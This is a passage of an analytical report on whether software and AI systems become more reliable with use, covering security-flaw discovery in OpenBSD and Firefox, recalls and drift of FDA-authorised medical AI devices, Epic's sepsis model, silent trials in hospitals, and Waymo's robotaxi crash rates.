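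Fixing a rare fault can add more risk than it removes, because the fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini describe faults that each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A customer who plans to run the program for ten more years has a 0.2% chance of encountering a given fault of this kind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 fix in 100 introduces a new fault that shows up about every two years. Installing the fix then carries a roughly 1% chance of causing a new failure in those ten years, five times the risk it removes.

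The developer has better reasons to repair the fault than any one customer does. With 10,000 customers, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running causes about two failures a year, and each needs attention. The developer can therefore be right to write the fix even though most customers are right not to install it. Adams's advice concerned accidental failures. It would be dangerous for security fixes, because an attacker who knows about a flaw can trigger it as often as they like.

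A count of past repairs is also hard to interpret. Fenton and Neil describe two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then caused almost no trouble in operation. One explanation is that testers had worked hardest on those modules and cleared them of faults, while the modules with few known faults had received little testing. Fenton and Neil couldn't confirm this because they had no data on testing effort. But a short list of known faults is weak evidence of quality unless the reader also knows how hard testers looked for them.

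### Security flaws in old code

Ordinary users find faults by accident, at a rate that depends on how often they use the program. People find security flaws mostly by searching for them, so the number reported depends on how many people search, how skilled they are, and how many flaws are left.

The most careful study of whether security improves with age is *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006). It examined OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority, and traced 140 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker might use) to the versions that introduced them. The vulnerabilities were reported between May 1998 and November 2005, a period that covered fifteen versions. Of the 140, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied. Code from that first version made up at least 61% of the last one, so old code produced about as many reports as its share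 of the program would suggest.

Security improved with age, but slowly. Reports of flaws in the old code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models, and only one, a growth model, fitted acceptably. It put the rate at one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It took at least 2.6 years for half of the old flaws to surface, and by the model's estimate about a third were still undiscovered after more than seven years, even though the project was actively looking for them.

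The newer code does not clearly show that the programmers improved. The first version after the starting one had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million new or changed lines, compared with 8.6 for the old code, while a version from two years later had none. Ozment and Schechter point out that the version with 33 introduced encryption software, which attracts people who search for flaws. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from finding and removing old flaws.

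The main weakness of this evidence is that reports fall when people lose interest in searching old code, even if many flaws remain. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they couldn't correct for this. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked at 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and 21 for the web server Tomcat, and found that the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. The causation could run either way, since more flaws also require more people to fix them. An earlier study by Rescorla, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. According to Ozment and Schechter, he found no convincing decline in that rate for three of the four operating systems he examined, though his database was unreliable about when each flaw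 had first appeared.

A falling rate of reports is also weak evidence of what would happen if searching took much less effort. Suppose an AI tool could have examined all ten million lines of the original OpenBSD code in 2005. It might have found many of the remaining third of the flaws within weeks, and reports would have risen sharply even though the code was no worse. The old record would still have been accurate, but only as a measure of what human searchers could find with the tools of the time.

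Security specialists disagree about how well a product's track record predicts its security. In the mailing list post *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) argued that a long history of bugs shouldn't count against a product's current security. He preferred to consider how thoroughly the product had been audited, by whom, and how complex its latest flaws were. The mail program Sendmail had a poor reputation, but its recent flaws were complex and far from obvious. Cowan (2006) replied that past performance is often among the best predictors, because security changes only when something else does, such as when a new maintainer takes over, and even then gradually. Christey's measures are probably more informative when an assessor can get them, because they come closer to measuring search effort, which a count of flaws leaves out.

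### The honeymoon of new releases

Growth models imply that a program is most vulnerable on the day of its release, when it still has all its easy flaws. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, found that attackers often need time before they can exploit these flaws. They examined 700 releases of 38 popular packages, including operating systems, browsers and server programs, and counted only vulnerabilities with a demonstrated working attack. The median time from release to the first such vulnerability was 110 days. In 62% of the releases, this wait was longer than the wait between the first vulnerability and the second, a pattern they call the honeymoon effect.

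The effect is moderate. Clark and colleagues measured a median ratio of 1.54 between the first wait and the second, or 1.8 for major releases. If flaws turned up at a constant rate, the median ratio would be 1, and the first wait would be longer than the second in half of all releases. The 700 releases are also far from independent, since one flaw can affect many versions of the same program. About 21% of the first flaws were already public when the release came out. When Clark and colleagues account for these, the median wait falls to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0, so the honeymoon depends on developers not shipping flaws that attackers already know.

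Clark and colleagues found that in 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a release also affected earlier versions. These flaws had gone unnoticed in at least one earlier release, so they can't have been especially easy to find. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high for flaws in new code as for flaws in inherited code, and Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers benefit from already knowing the old code. Programmers often reuse a component because it has worked well for years. That record is a good reason to expect few accidental failures, but attackers have also had those years to study the component.

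A product's first year can be a misleading guide to how many vulnerabilities people will find in it later. People found 28 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in its first year. During the first year of its successor, Vista, when XP had been out for six years, they found 119 in XP and 66 in Vista. Microsoft attributed Vista's lower count to better development methods, but Vista's count was higher than XP's had been at the same age. Neither comparison settles whether those methods made Vista more secure, because the number of people looking for flaws had probably changed as well.

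The OpenBSD results and the honeymoon effect are compatible. Clark and colleagues think their data fit an S-shaped curve, in which discoveries start slowly, speed up as attackers learn the system, and slow down as flaws run out. They looked mainly at the beginning of this curve, while Ozment and Schechter followed code over many years. Three months without a known security flaw is very weak evidence that a new product is secure, because the median release goes about that long anyway.

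### Can learned models show reliability growth?

Bishop and Bloomfield's theory can cover a learned model, even though the model's errors aren't separate mistakes in lines of code, because it defines a fault as a set of inputs on which the program goes wrong. The fault's rate is the probability that an input met in use belongs to that set. An AI agent that mishandles foreign-currency invoices has a fault in this sense. After the first such failure, its developers can collect several hundred similar invoices with the right answers, retrain the model and check that the error has gone. Common errors would appear first and disappear first, as they do in ordinary programs. If the number of such errors is limited and none returns after being fixed, the N/(et) bound applies to the agent, with t counted in tasks instead of hours.

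The number of faults in an AI system is probably not limited. A program of 50,000 lines has a finite number of faults, and experience with similar programs gives some idea how many, but nobody has a comparable way to count the kinds of situation that a language model or a driving system will get wrong. Bishop and Bloomfield consider an extreme case in which a program has infinitely many faults, each with an infinitely small failure rate. Testing and correction then leave the program's overall failure rate unchanged, because each repair removes a fault that would almost never have come up again. A driving system that meets a slightly different strange situation every week may be close to this case.

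Retraining can also bring old errors back. Suppose an agent started with 100 kinds of error and each monthly retraining reopens ten of them. Those ten get at most about 730 hours of exposure before the next retraining, so even at the end of the month they can still cause up to 10/(e × 730), or about 0.005, failures an hour. That exceeds the bound for the whole earlier program after 10,000 hours, and it doesn't fall however long the agent is in service. Regression tests built from past failures limit the problem, though a model may pass those exact tests and still fail on close variants.

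The other assumptions are also weaker for learned models. A plausible wrong answer is harder to notice than a crash, so it may go unreported many times before anyone fixes its cause. Many language models also generate text partly at random, so an error may not reappear in a test, simply by chance. Drift also changes how often each kind of error occurs, even if nobody changes the model.

A developer can check whether repairs are achieving growth by multiplying the current failure rate by the total exposure so far. Under the bound this product can't exceed N/e, so N must be at least e times the product. Take an agent (again with invented figures) that fails on 1 task in 100 after 10,000 tasks, 1 in 400 after 100,000, and 1 in 1,000 after a million. Its failure rate has fallen tenfold, which looks like good progress. But the products are 100, 250 and 1,000, so the smallest number of errors that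 could explain the record has risen from 272 to about 2,700. Use is revealing new kinds of error almost as fast as the developers remove the old ones. Such a rise doesn't by itself set learned models apart, since Littlewood and Strigini's command and control system showed one too. With a finite number of faults it has to level off eventually, and a developer who sees no sign of that shouldn't extrapolate the improvement. (A later section covers growth models fitted to driverless-car data.)

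The effect of attackers' familiarity probably applies to learned models more directly than reliability growth does. Anyone can try last year's jailbreaks on a new model the day it appears, and if one works, the model has no honeymoon period between its release and its first known vulnerability.

Repairs outside the model fit the theory best. If the agent's developers add a rule that sends every foreign-currency payment to a member of staff, the agent can no longer make that mistake alone, however retraining changes its weights. The rule is ordinary software, with few possible faults that stay fixed once someone corrects them. But staff have to handle those payments for as long as the rule stays in place.

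## Recalls and drift of medical AI after approval

Medical devices are among the few AI products with a public record of failures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, about three quarters of them for radiology, and a database of recalls. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a recall is any removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers to break its rules, so a recalled device may stay on the market. It adds that manufacturers nearly always start recalls voluntarily. Researchers can match the list with the database to see whether AI devices fail often at first and less often later, as on the left-hand side of the bathtub curve.

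### Recall risk by age

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route. Nearly all AI devices take this route, which doesn't require a prospective test on patients.

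Recall-free survival, the estimated share of devices without a recall so far, was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The yearly risk for devices that had no earlier recall follows from these figures:

first year: 1 − 0.966 = 3.4%

second and third years: 1 − (0.935/0.966)^(1/2) = 1.6% a year

fourth and fifth years: 1 − (0.918/0.935)^(1/2) = 0.9% a year

A device with three clean years behind it therefore had about a quarter of a new device's yearly risk.

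Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, give a different picture of the first year. They followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%). The median time to recall was 458 days, so more than half of the recalled devices got through their first year. Ren and colleagues also fitted a Weibull model, in which the probability of a recall by time t has the form

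F(t) = 1 − exp(−c t^α)

The constant c depends on the type of device. The exponent α is below 1 if the risk falls with age, above 1 if it rises, and 1 if it stays constant. For a typical radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no clinical study, the modeled risk of recall is 0.42% within 30 days and 4.91% within 365. A constant risk of 0.42% every 30 days would add up to 5.0% over a year, so α is about 0.99 and the risk barely changes with age. These estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.10 to 1.67% at 30 days and 1.6 to 16.8% at 365.

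### Why the two pictures differ

A first-year recall risk of 3.4% among 950 devices means about 30 recalled devices, but the median reported by Ren and colleagues implies at most 21 for nearly the same list of products. The two teams probably matched recalls to devices in different ways.

The 43.4% is also a percentage of recall events, not of devices. Recalled devices had an average of three events each. A device recalled five times in its first year adds five to the early total but only one to the survival curve.

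The rapid growth of the market also makes recalls look early. *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) counts more than 1,300 AI devices by July 2025, over 80% of them cleared in the previous five years. A device cleared in 2023 could have had an early recall by the end of 2024 but not a late one, so most recalls would be early even if the risk of recall stayed the same as devices aged. The survival estimates correct for this by counting each device only for as long as researchers could observe it. But the estimates for the fourth and fifth years rely entirely on devices cleared by 2021, which may differ from the newer products that dominate the first-year figure.

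Ren and colleagues' data may contain a late fall in recall risk that their model can't show. Their quartiles imply that manufacturers recalled about 11 devices in the first 263 days after authorisation, another 11 in the next 195 days, and 11 more in the 634 days after that. The pace didn't slow for 15 months, then dropped to about a third, though part of the drop must be because fewer devices had been followed for that long. Their Weibull curve has a single α for a device's whole life, so it can't represent a steady risk that later falls.

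The overall recall rate can show a real fall without any device becoming safer, because recalls remove the bad products from the count. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 7% of devices have a serious fault that gives them a 45% chance of recall each year, the other 93% have a 0.4% chance, and nobody improves any of them. After one, three and five years, 96.5%, 93.1% and 91.5% of the devices would still have no recall, which is almost exactly what Lee and colleagues found. Ren and colleagues' model compares devices of the same type, which removes some of this effect and may be another reason why its risk looks flatter.

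The cause of the fall in recalls hardly matters to a hospital choosing between two products, because a device that has gone three years without a recall is less likely to be a bad one. But the recall data can't show that use and repair have made these devices more reliable.

### Clinical studies and sales

Both teams examined whether devices tested on patients before approval were recalled less often. Lee and colleagues estimate that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study, 2.6% of those with one, and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing.

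The threefold difference shrinks after adjustment for other characteristics. For the typical device above, the one-year risk is 4.91% without a study and 3.69% with one, with widely overlapping intervals. Hardware seems to matter more, since manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with a physical device but only 2.1% of stand-alone programs. The studies are probably worth having, but they don't explain the whole gap, and companies that pay for them may also be more careful in other ways.

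Grasel and colleagues trained a model to predict recalls from a device's regulatory history. Its average AUC, the ranking score used in the ageing experiments, was 99.3%, which is hard to believe with only 59 recalled devices. The recalled and non-recalled devices came from separate files with different columns, and a language model filled in the missing data, mostly for the recalled devices. The recall model may have learned to recognise which file a device came from.

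None of these figures are adjusted for how much each device was used, and a device that no hospital bought keeps a clean record because it has no chance to fail. In Lee and colleagues' study, publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recall events, about ten times as many per device as other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early. A simpler explanation is that they sell more. If their products read ten times as many scans, the recall rate per scan would be about the same.

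Accounting for how much each device is used could also change the trend with age. If a device reads ten times as many scans in its fifth year as in its first, a fall in yearly risk from 3.4% to 0.9% is a nearly fortyfold fall per scan. If hospitals have mostly stopped using it by then, the fall may have nothing to do with reliability.

### Failures that never become recalls

A recall starts only after somebody has noticed a fault, traced it to the device and decided that it breaks the rules. This can take a long time, so a device is usually older at recall than it was when the trouble began. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so a company can correct an error quickly without it appearing in these statistics.

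Chen and colleagues examined the stated causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design accounted for 42% and changes to the software for 4%, while 23% were still under investigation. None were in the FDA category "software in the use environment", which is probably the closest to drift. Drift may never have done enough harm to require a recall, but it would also be very hard to notice. A program could miss 10% of brain bleeds in its first year and 15% in its fourth without producing an error message. A hospital would find out only by comparing the program's results with later diagnoses, but according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), monitoring in radiology often depends on informal feedback and occasional audits.

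Official problem reports fill only part of this gap. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse event database and the safety notices of 18 European countries. They found no entries for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device works well.

A medical AI system can stop working even though its accuracy has not declined. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, built and uses itself. Weekly counts of how often each algorithm ran showed that two had stopped receiving images. In one case, somebody had changed the text that describes a type of MRI scan, and the software that distributes images no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the hospital's technical systems had cut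 off an algorithm that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. The hospital retired that algorithm because it already had another model that did much the same job. Neither algorithm had become less accurate, and an accuracy check would have had no new results to examine.

### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, and several independent evaluations then found that it was poor at ranking patients by risk and at estimating that risk. This is the best-known failure of a hospital model, and it involved no recall.

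The sepsis model's main problems were probably there from the start rather than caused by age. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that one cause was the use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model can score well in a test by telling them what they know. The pandemic then added a sudden change. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues note that the sepsis model produced more alerts early in the pandemic, which probably disrupted care.

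Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it at four health systems that had switched to the new version but left the old one running unseen in the background. Over 227,091 hospital visits, the old version's AUC ranged from 65 to 84% and the new one's from 82 to 92%. With both set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7 to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis, compared with 13 to 26% for the new one. The gap shows what a hospital gives up by keeping the old version, but it isn't a measure of ageing, because the new version is also a more flexible type of model and was adjusted to local data. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the 2018 version, while 95 had moved to its successor.

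The accuracy of the new version depends heavily on whether it is measured per patient or per score. The system calculates a score every 15 minutes, so a week-long stay produces hundreds. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) assessed it on 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUC was 86% when judged by each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 62% when every score was judged separately. By the second measure, only 4% of alerts were right. A vendor that reports the first figure and a nurse who answers the alerts can therefore honestly disagree about how good the system's record is.

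Epic's other tools show a similar gap. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that Epic's models generally had lower and much more variable AUCs in independent studies than in the company's own.

### Hospital models followed for several years

To measure ageing itself, researchers need figures for the same unchanged model over several years. Three studies produced such figures by applying an old model to stored records from later years. Kolla and colleagues studied a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) covers a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a bed, and *Simulation of covariate and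 concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) covers a similar model that uses emergency triage data.

| Model | Period | AUC, start and later | Practical measure, start and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans at high risk | 2016 and 2020 | Stable | Share of flagged patients who went to hospital or died: 18.3%, then 14.3% |
| Children's emergency admissions | 2019 and 2024 | 85.2%, then 79.9% | Daily error in predicted beds: 2.73, then 10.6 |
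| Admissions predicted at triage | 2016–17 training data, then the 2018–23 average | 86.0%, then 87.5% | Daily error in predicted beds: 0.04, then 7.42 |

The veterans' model got worse even though it ranked patients as well as before. It always flags the 10% of patients with the highest scores, and in both 2016 and 2020 it flagged about 48% of those who later went to hospital or died. But these outcomes became rarer during the pandemic, falling from 3.76% of all patients to 2.97%. The share of flagged patients who had the outcome therefore fell to about 0.48 × 2.97/10, or 14.3%, which is the figure in the table. The model flagged about 18,000 more people unnecessarily in 2020 than in 2016, and its risk estimates had become inaccurate for the patients with the highest scores.

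Kolla and colleagues found that none of their measures changed significantly before the pandemic. This is reassuring, but it covers only three years. The training data came from the first of those years, and the health service did not start using the model until January 2019.

The children's model shows clearer ageing. A version retrained every week also lost some accuracy, falling from 85.1% to 83.8%, so prediction had become slightly harder for any model. The unchanged model scored 3.9 points below the retrained version in 2024, an ageing effect of about 4.7% by the formula given earlier. Over the same period, the retrained version's bed error fell from 2.47 to 1.78, while the unchanged model's almost quadrupled. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining.

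The triage model had aged, but a hospital could easily have missed this because the model ranked patients slightly better in later years than on its training data. A version retrained every six months averaged 89.3%, almost two points more. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. The bed forecast suffered more than the ranking in this study too, because it adds up the predicted risks. If every patient's predicted risk is a little too low, the order of patients stays the same but the total is too low every day. A hospital can therefore tolerate more drift in a model it uses to decide whom to see first than in one it uses to plan beds.

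Models also perform worse in live use, though often only slightly. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) reports a modest but statistically significant fall in AUC for a model that predicts deaths after surgery, though its performance remained high. The patients also differed, since the original data included outpatients and the live system covered only inpatients. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) reports that the sensitivity of programs that detect bleeding in the brain is 7 to 8% lower in clinical use than on benchmarks. Such losses can appear on the first day of use, before the model has aged.

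### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on its current patients' data but hides the output from the staff treating them, so the model's mistakes don't affect care. Researchers later compare its predictions with what happened to the patients.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model tested at a children's hospital in Toronto that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUC of 90%. It caught 92% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 69% of the others. Between August and December 2020, the team ran it silently on 523 new kidney images. The AUC was 50%, no better than chance, because the model classed every kidney as obstructed. If clinicians had used its predictions, many healthy infants could have been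 sent for tests that involve needles, catheters and radiation.

The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC by only one point. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files, which gave the model different inputs even after the same preparation. Saving the new images as JPEGs before analysis raised the AUC to 85%. The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 images, where its AUC was 91%. It now identified 97% of obstructed kidneys but correctly cleared only 54% of the others, so it would raise more false alarms than expected from the first test.

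A retrospective test was very unlikely to find this fault, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Retrospective tests miss other faults for similar reasons. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results, in which AUCs were generally several points lower than on stored data. One likely reason is that the hospital's archive made some information appear available at the time of prediction when it had not yet reached the live system. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) adds that delays and the number of alerts can make even an accurate model impractical.

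The mix of patients can also differ between testing and live use. In 2020, researchers silently ran a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate within four days. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (2021) reports that patients deteriorated in that time after 10.1% of the 375 live examinations, compared with 20.3% in the retrospective test data. If a model caught 80% of the patients who get worse and correctly cleared 80% of the rest, about half of its warnings would be right at the retrospective rate, but fewer than a third at the live rate.

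Hospitals have no agreed way to run these trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) notes that terms and reporting vary widely and that formal guidance is missing. The researchers behind Project CANAIRI, which is writing such guidance, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. (A later section covers what regulators require after approval.)

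Doctors never see the model during a silent trial, so the trial can't show how they will react to it. The trial also covers only the conditions that hold while it runs. If the Toronto hospital had changed its image format in January 2021 instead, the original model could have passed the trial in December and failed a month later. A new label on a scan stopped the Mayo Clinic's MRI algorithm even though it had been in full use since May 2022. Hospitals therefore have reason to repeat a short silent trial whenever they change a scanner, a file format or a record system, no matter how long the model has worked without trouble.

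## Driverless cars and their accumulated miles

Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes how far its robotaxis have driven, whereas recall statistics for medical devices leave out how much hospitals used each device. According to Waymo's online safety hub, the robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is enough to measure how often they are in crashes that injure people, but not yet how often they are in fatal crashes.

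### Takeovers, crashes and human drivers

While a car still has a test driver, its failures are usually counted as disengagements, when the human takes over from the software. California requires every company that tests there to report its disengagements once a year. Once there is no test driver, crashes are counted instead. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, explain that any physical contact counted at first, and that a rule change in June 2025 brought the reporting threshold closer to the one for police reports by human drivers.

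Human drivers report far fewer of their crashes than robotaxi companies do. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. A fair comparison has to add the missing human crashes or leave out the trivial robotaxi ones. It also has to use the same unit for both. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right benchmark. Using the first would make its cars look about 70% worse than they are.

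### Forecasting disengagements

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) fitted reliability growth models to the 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. The reports give only monthly totals, so the team placed each month's disengagements at random over that month's miles, and repeated this to see whether the placement mattered. After each disengagement, the models predicted how far the cars would drive before the next one.

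The models disagreed, so the team checked their forecasts against the actual distances to the next disengagement. If a well-calibrated model gives a 30% chance that the next disengagement will occur within a certain distance, it should occur within that distance 30% of the time, and the same should hold for every other percentage. Most of the models failed this test. Some were consistently too optimistic and others consistently too pessimistic.

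Consistent errors can be corrected. If only 20% of past distances fell below a model's 30% mark, for example, the model was too pessimistic, and its 30% mark can serve as the new 20% mark. After this recalibration, four of the five models that the paper compares in detail roughly agreed. The fifth remained more optimistic and was generally less accurate than the others from the 400th disengagement onwards. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

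Zhao and colleagues recommend such forecasts for planning road tests but reject them as evidence of safety. A growth model extends the past trend, which the latest software change may have broken. If an update made disengagements ten times as frequent, the forecast would still put the next one about 7,500 miles away, when it would typically come after about 750. With a test driver on board, an early disengagement reveals the broken trend at little risk, but when the forecast is of fatal crashes, the first sign is a death.

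Disengagements are also a doubtful stand-in for crashes. Test drivers used to good software may fail to take over when they should, which lowers the count without making the car safer. A company may also try to lower the count instead of improving safety. Zhao and colleagues cite one study in which disengagements became rarer as the miles added up, and another in which the crash rate appeared constant over time.

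### Crash rates after 271 million miles

Waymo's hub compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The 95% intervals are exact Poisson intervals for those counts, calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

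| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

If the benchmark is fair, the cars have driven enough miles to settle all three comparisons. Waymo did the analysis itself, but its methods come from peer-reviewed papers and outsiders can download the data. Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance when driverless cars move to new conditions, summarises a study of 25.3 million miles led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. In that study, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the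 average for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

The most independent study is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. For a preprint covering July 2021 to December 2024, they read reports of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. According to Collision Repair Mag, they found 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. A Poisson interval around the 64 crashes puts the reduction between about 60 and 76%. The judgements are subjective, and the mileage figures still come from Waymo.

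The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. They measure different outcomes, but their benchmarks probably also contribute to the gap. Teoh and colleagues use the human crash rate for the whole urban area, including its quieter parts. If Waymo's cars spend most of their time in dense traffic, this comparison understates their safety. Waymo's own benchmark avoids this problem but depends on a statistical adjustment.

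### Deaths

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatalities. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo. One was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco, which happened in January 2025 according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026). A motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo in Arizona in 2025, and a pedestrian died in a crash in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three, but the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault.

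The first two crashes appear to fall within the 271 million miles. Two fatal crashes over that distance are compatible with any rate from about 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. RAND's figure for human drivers is 1.09, so the cars' rate could be a twelfth of the human rate or more than double it. A benchmark for city streets that counted vehicles instead of crashes would differ somewhat from RAND's. The large reduction in injuries makes the second possibility unlikely, but that is an inference from milder crashes, not a measurement of deaths.

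### Did the cars improve with mileage?

The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Part of the fall must come from the rule change, which removed many minor incidents from the reports. The 2023 figure also looks too high. Teoh and colleagues judged fewer than a fifth of Waymo's reported crashes serious enough for the police, so their 64 serious cases imply roughly 350 reported crashes, or seven per million driverless miles. The figure of 57 may count crashes of cars with test drivers but not the miles those cars drove.

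Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes has hardly changed as its cars have driven more miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports an injury crash rate 80% lower than that of human drivers after 7.1 million miles. The reduction was 82% after about 170 million miles, according to Waymo's own update, and 82% after 271 million. These figures are cumulative, but most of the miles are recent, so a large improvement would be visible. However, the method changed between estimates, and the cars moved into new districts, so better driving may have offset harder conditions.

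The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% in December 2025 to 95% in June 2026. Those percentages imply three serious crashes by December and none in the next 100 million miles. A run that good would happen about 17% of the time even with no improvement. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also found a falling incident rate per mile between 2020 and 2024, but chance could easily explain it (p = 0.274). The paper notes that its incidents come from several places while its miles come only from California.

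If driverless cars crashed more often when they entered a new city, the increase would be hard to detect because they drive few miles there at first. Waymo drove 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 140,000 in Los Angeles in 2023. Human drivers would average fewer than one police-reportable crash over either distance. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but they had only 555,000 miles of data, a distance over which human drivers would average about two crashes.

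By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 87% in Atlanta, the newest city in its comparison, and smallest in Los Angeles, at 65%. The newer cities therefore don't look worse than the older ones. But none of these studies tracks a city's crash rate from the first mile, so there is no good evidence on whether the early months are riskier.

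### Faults that surfaced late

Crash rates miss faults that seldom end in a crash. In September 2025 a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. By the end of that month Waymo's cars had driven 127 million driverless miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). NHTSA began an investigation in October. Austin's school district then listed 19 times a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped bus, once while a pupil was still in the road. At least five came after Waymo said it had fixed the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

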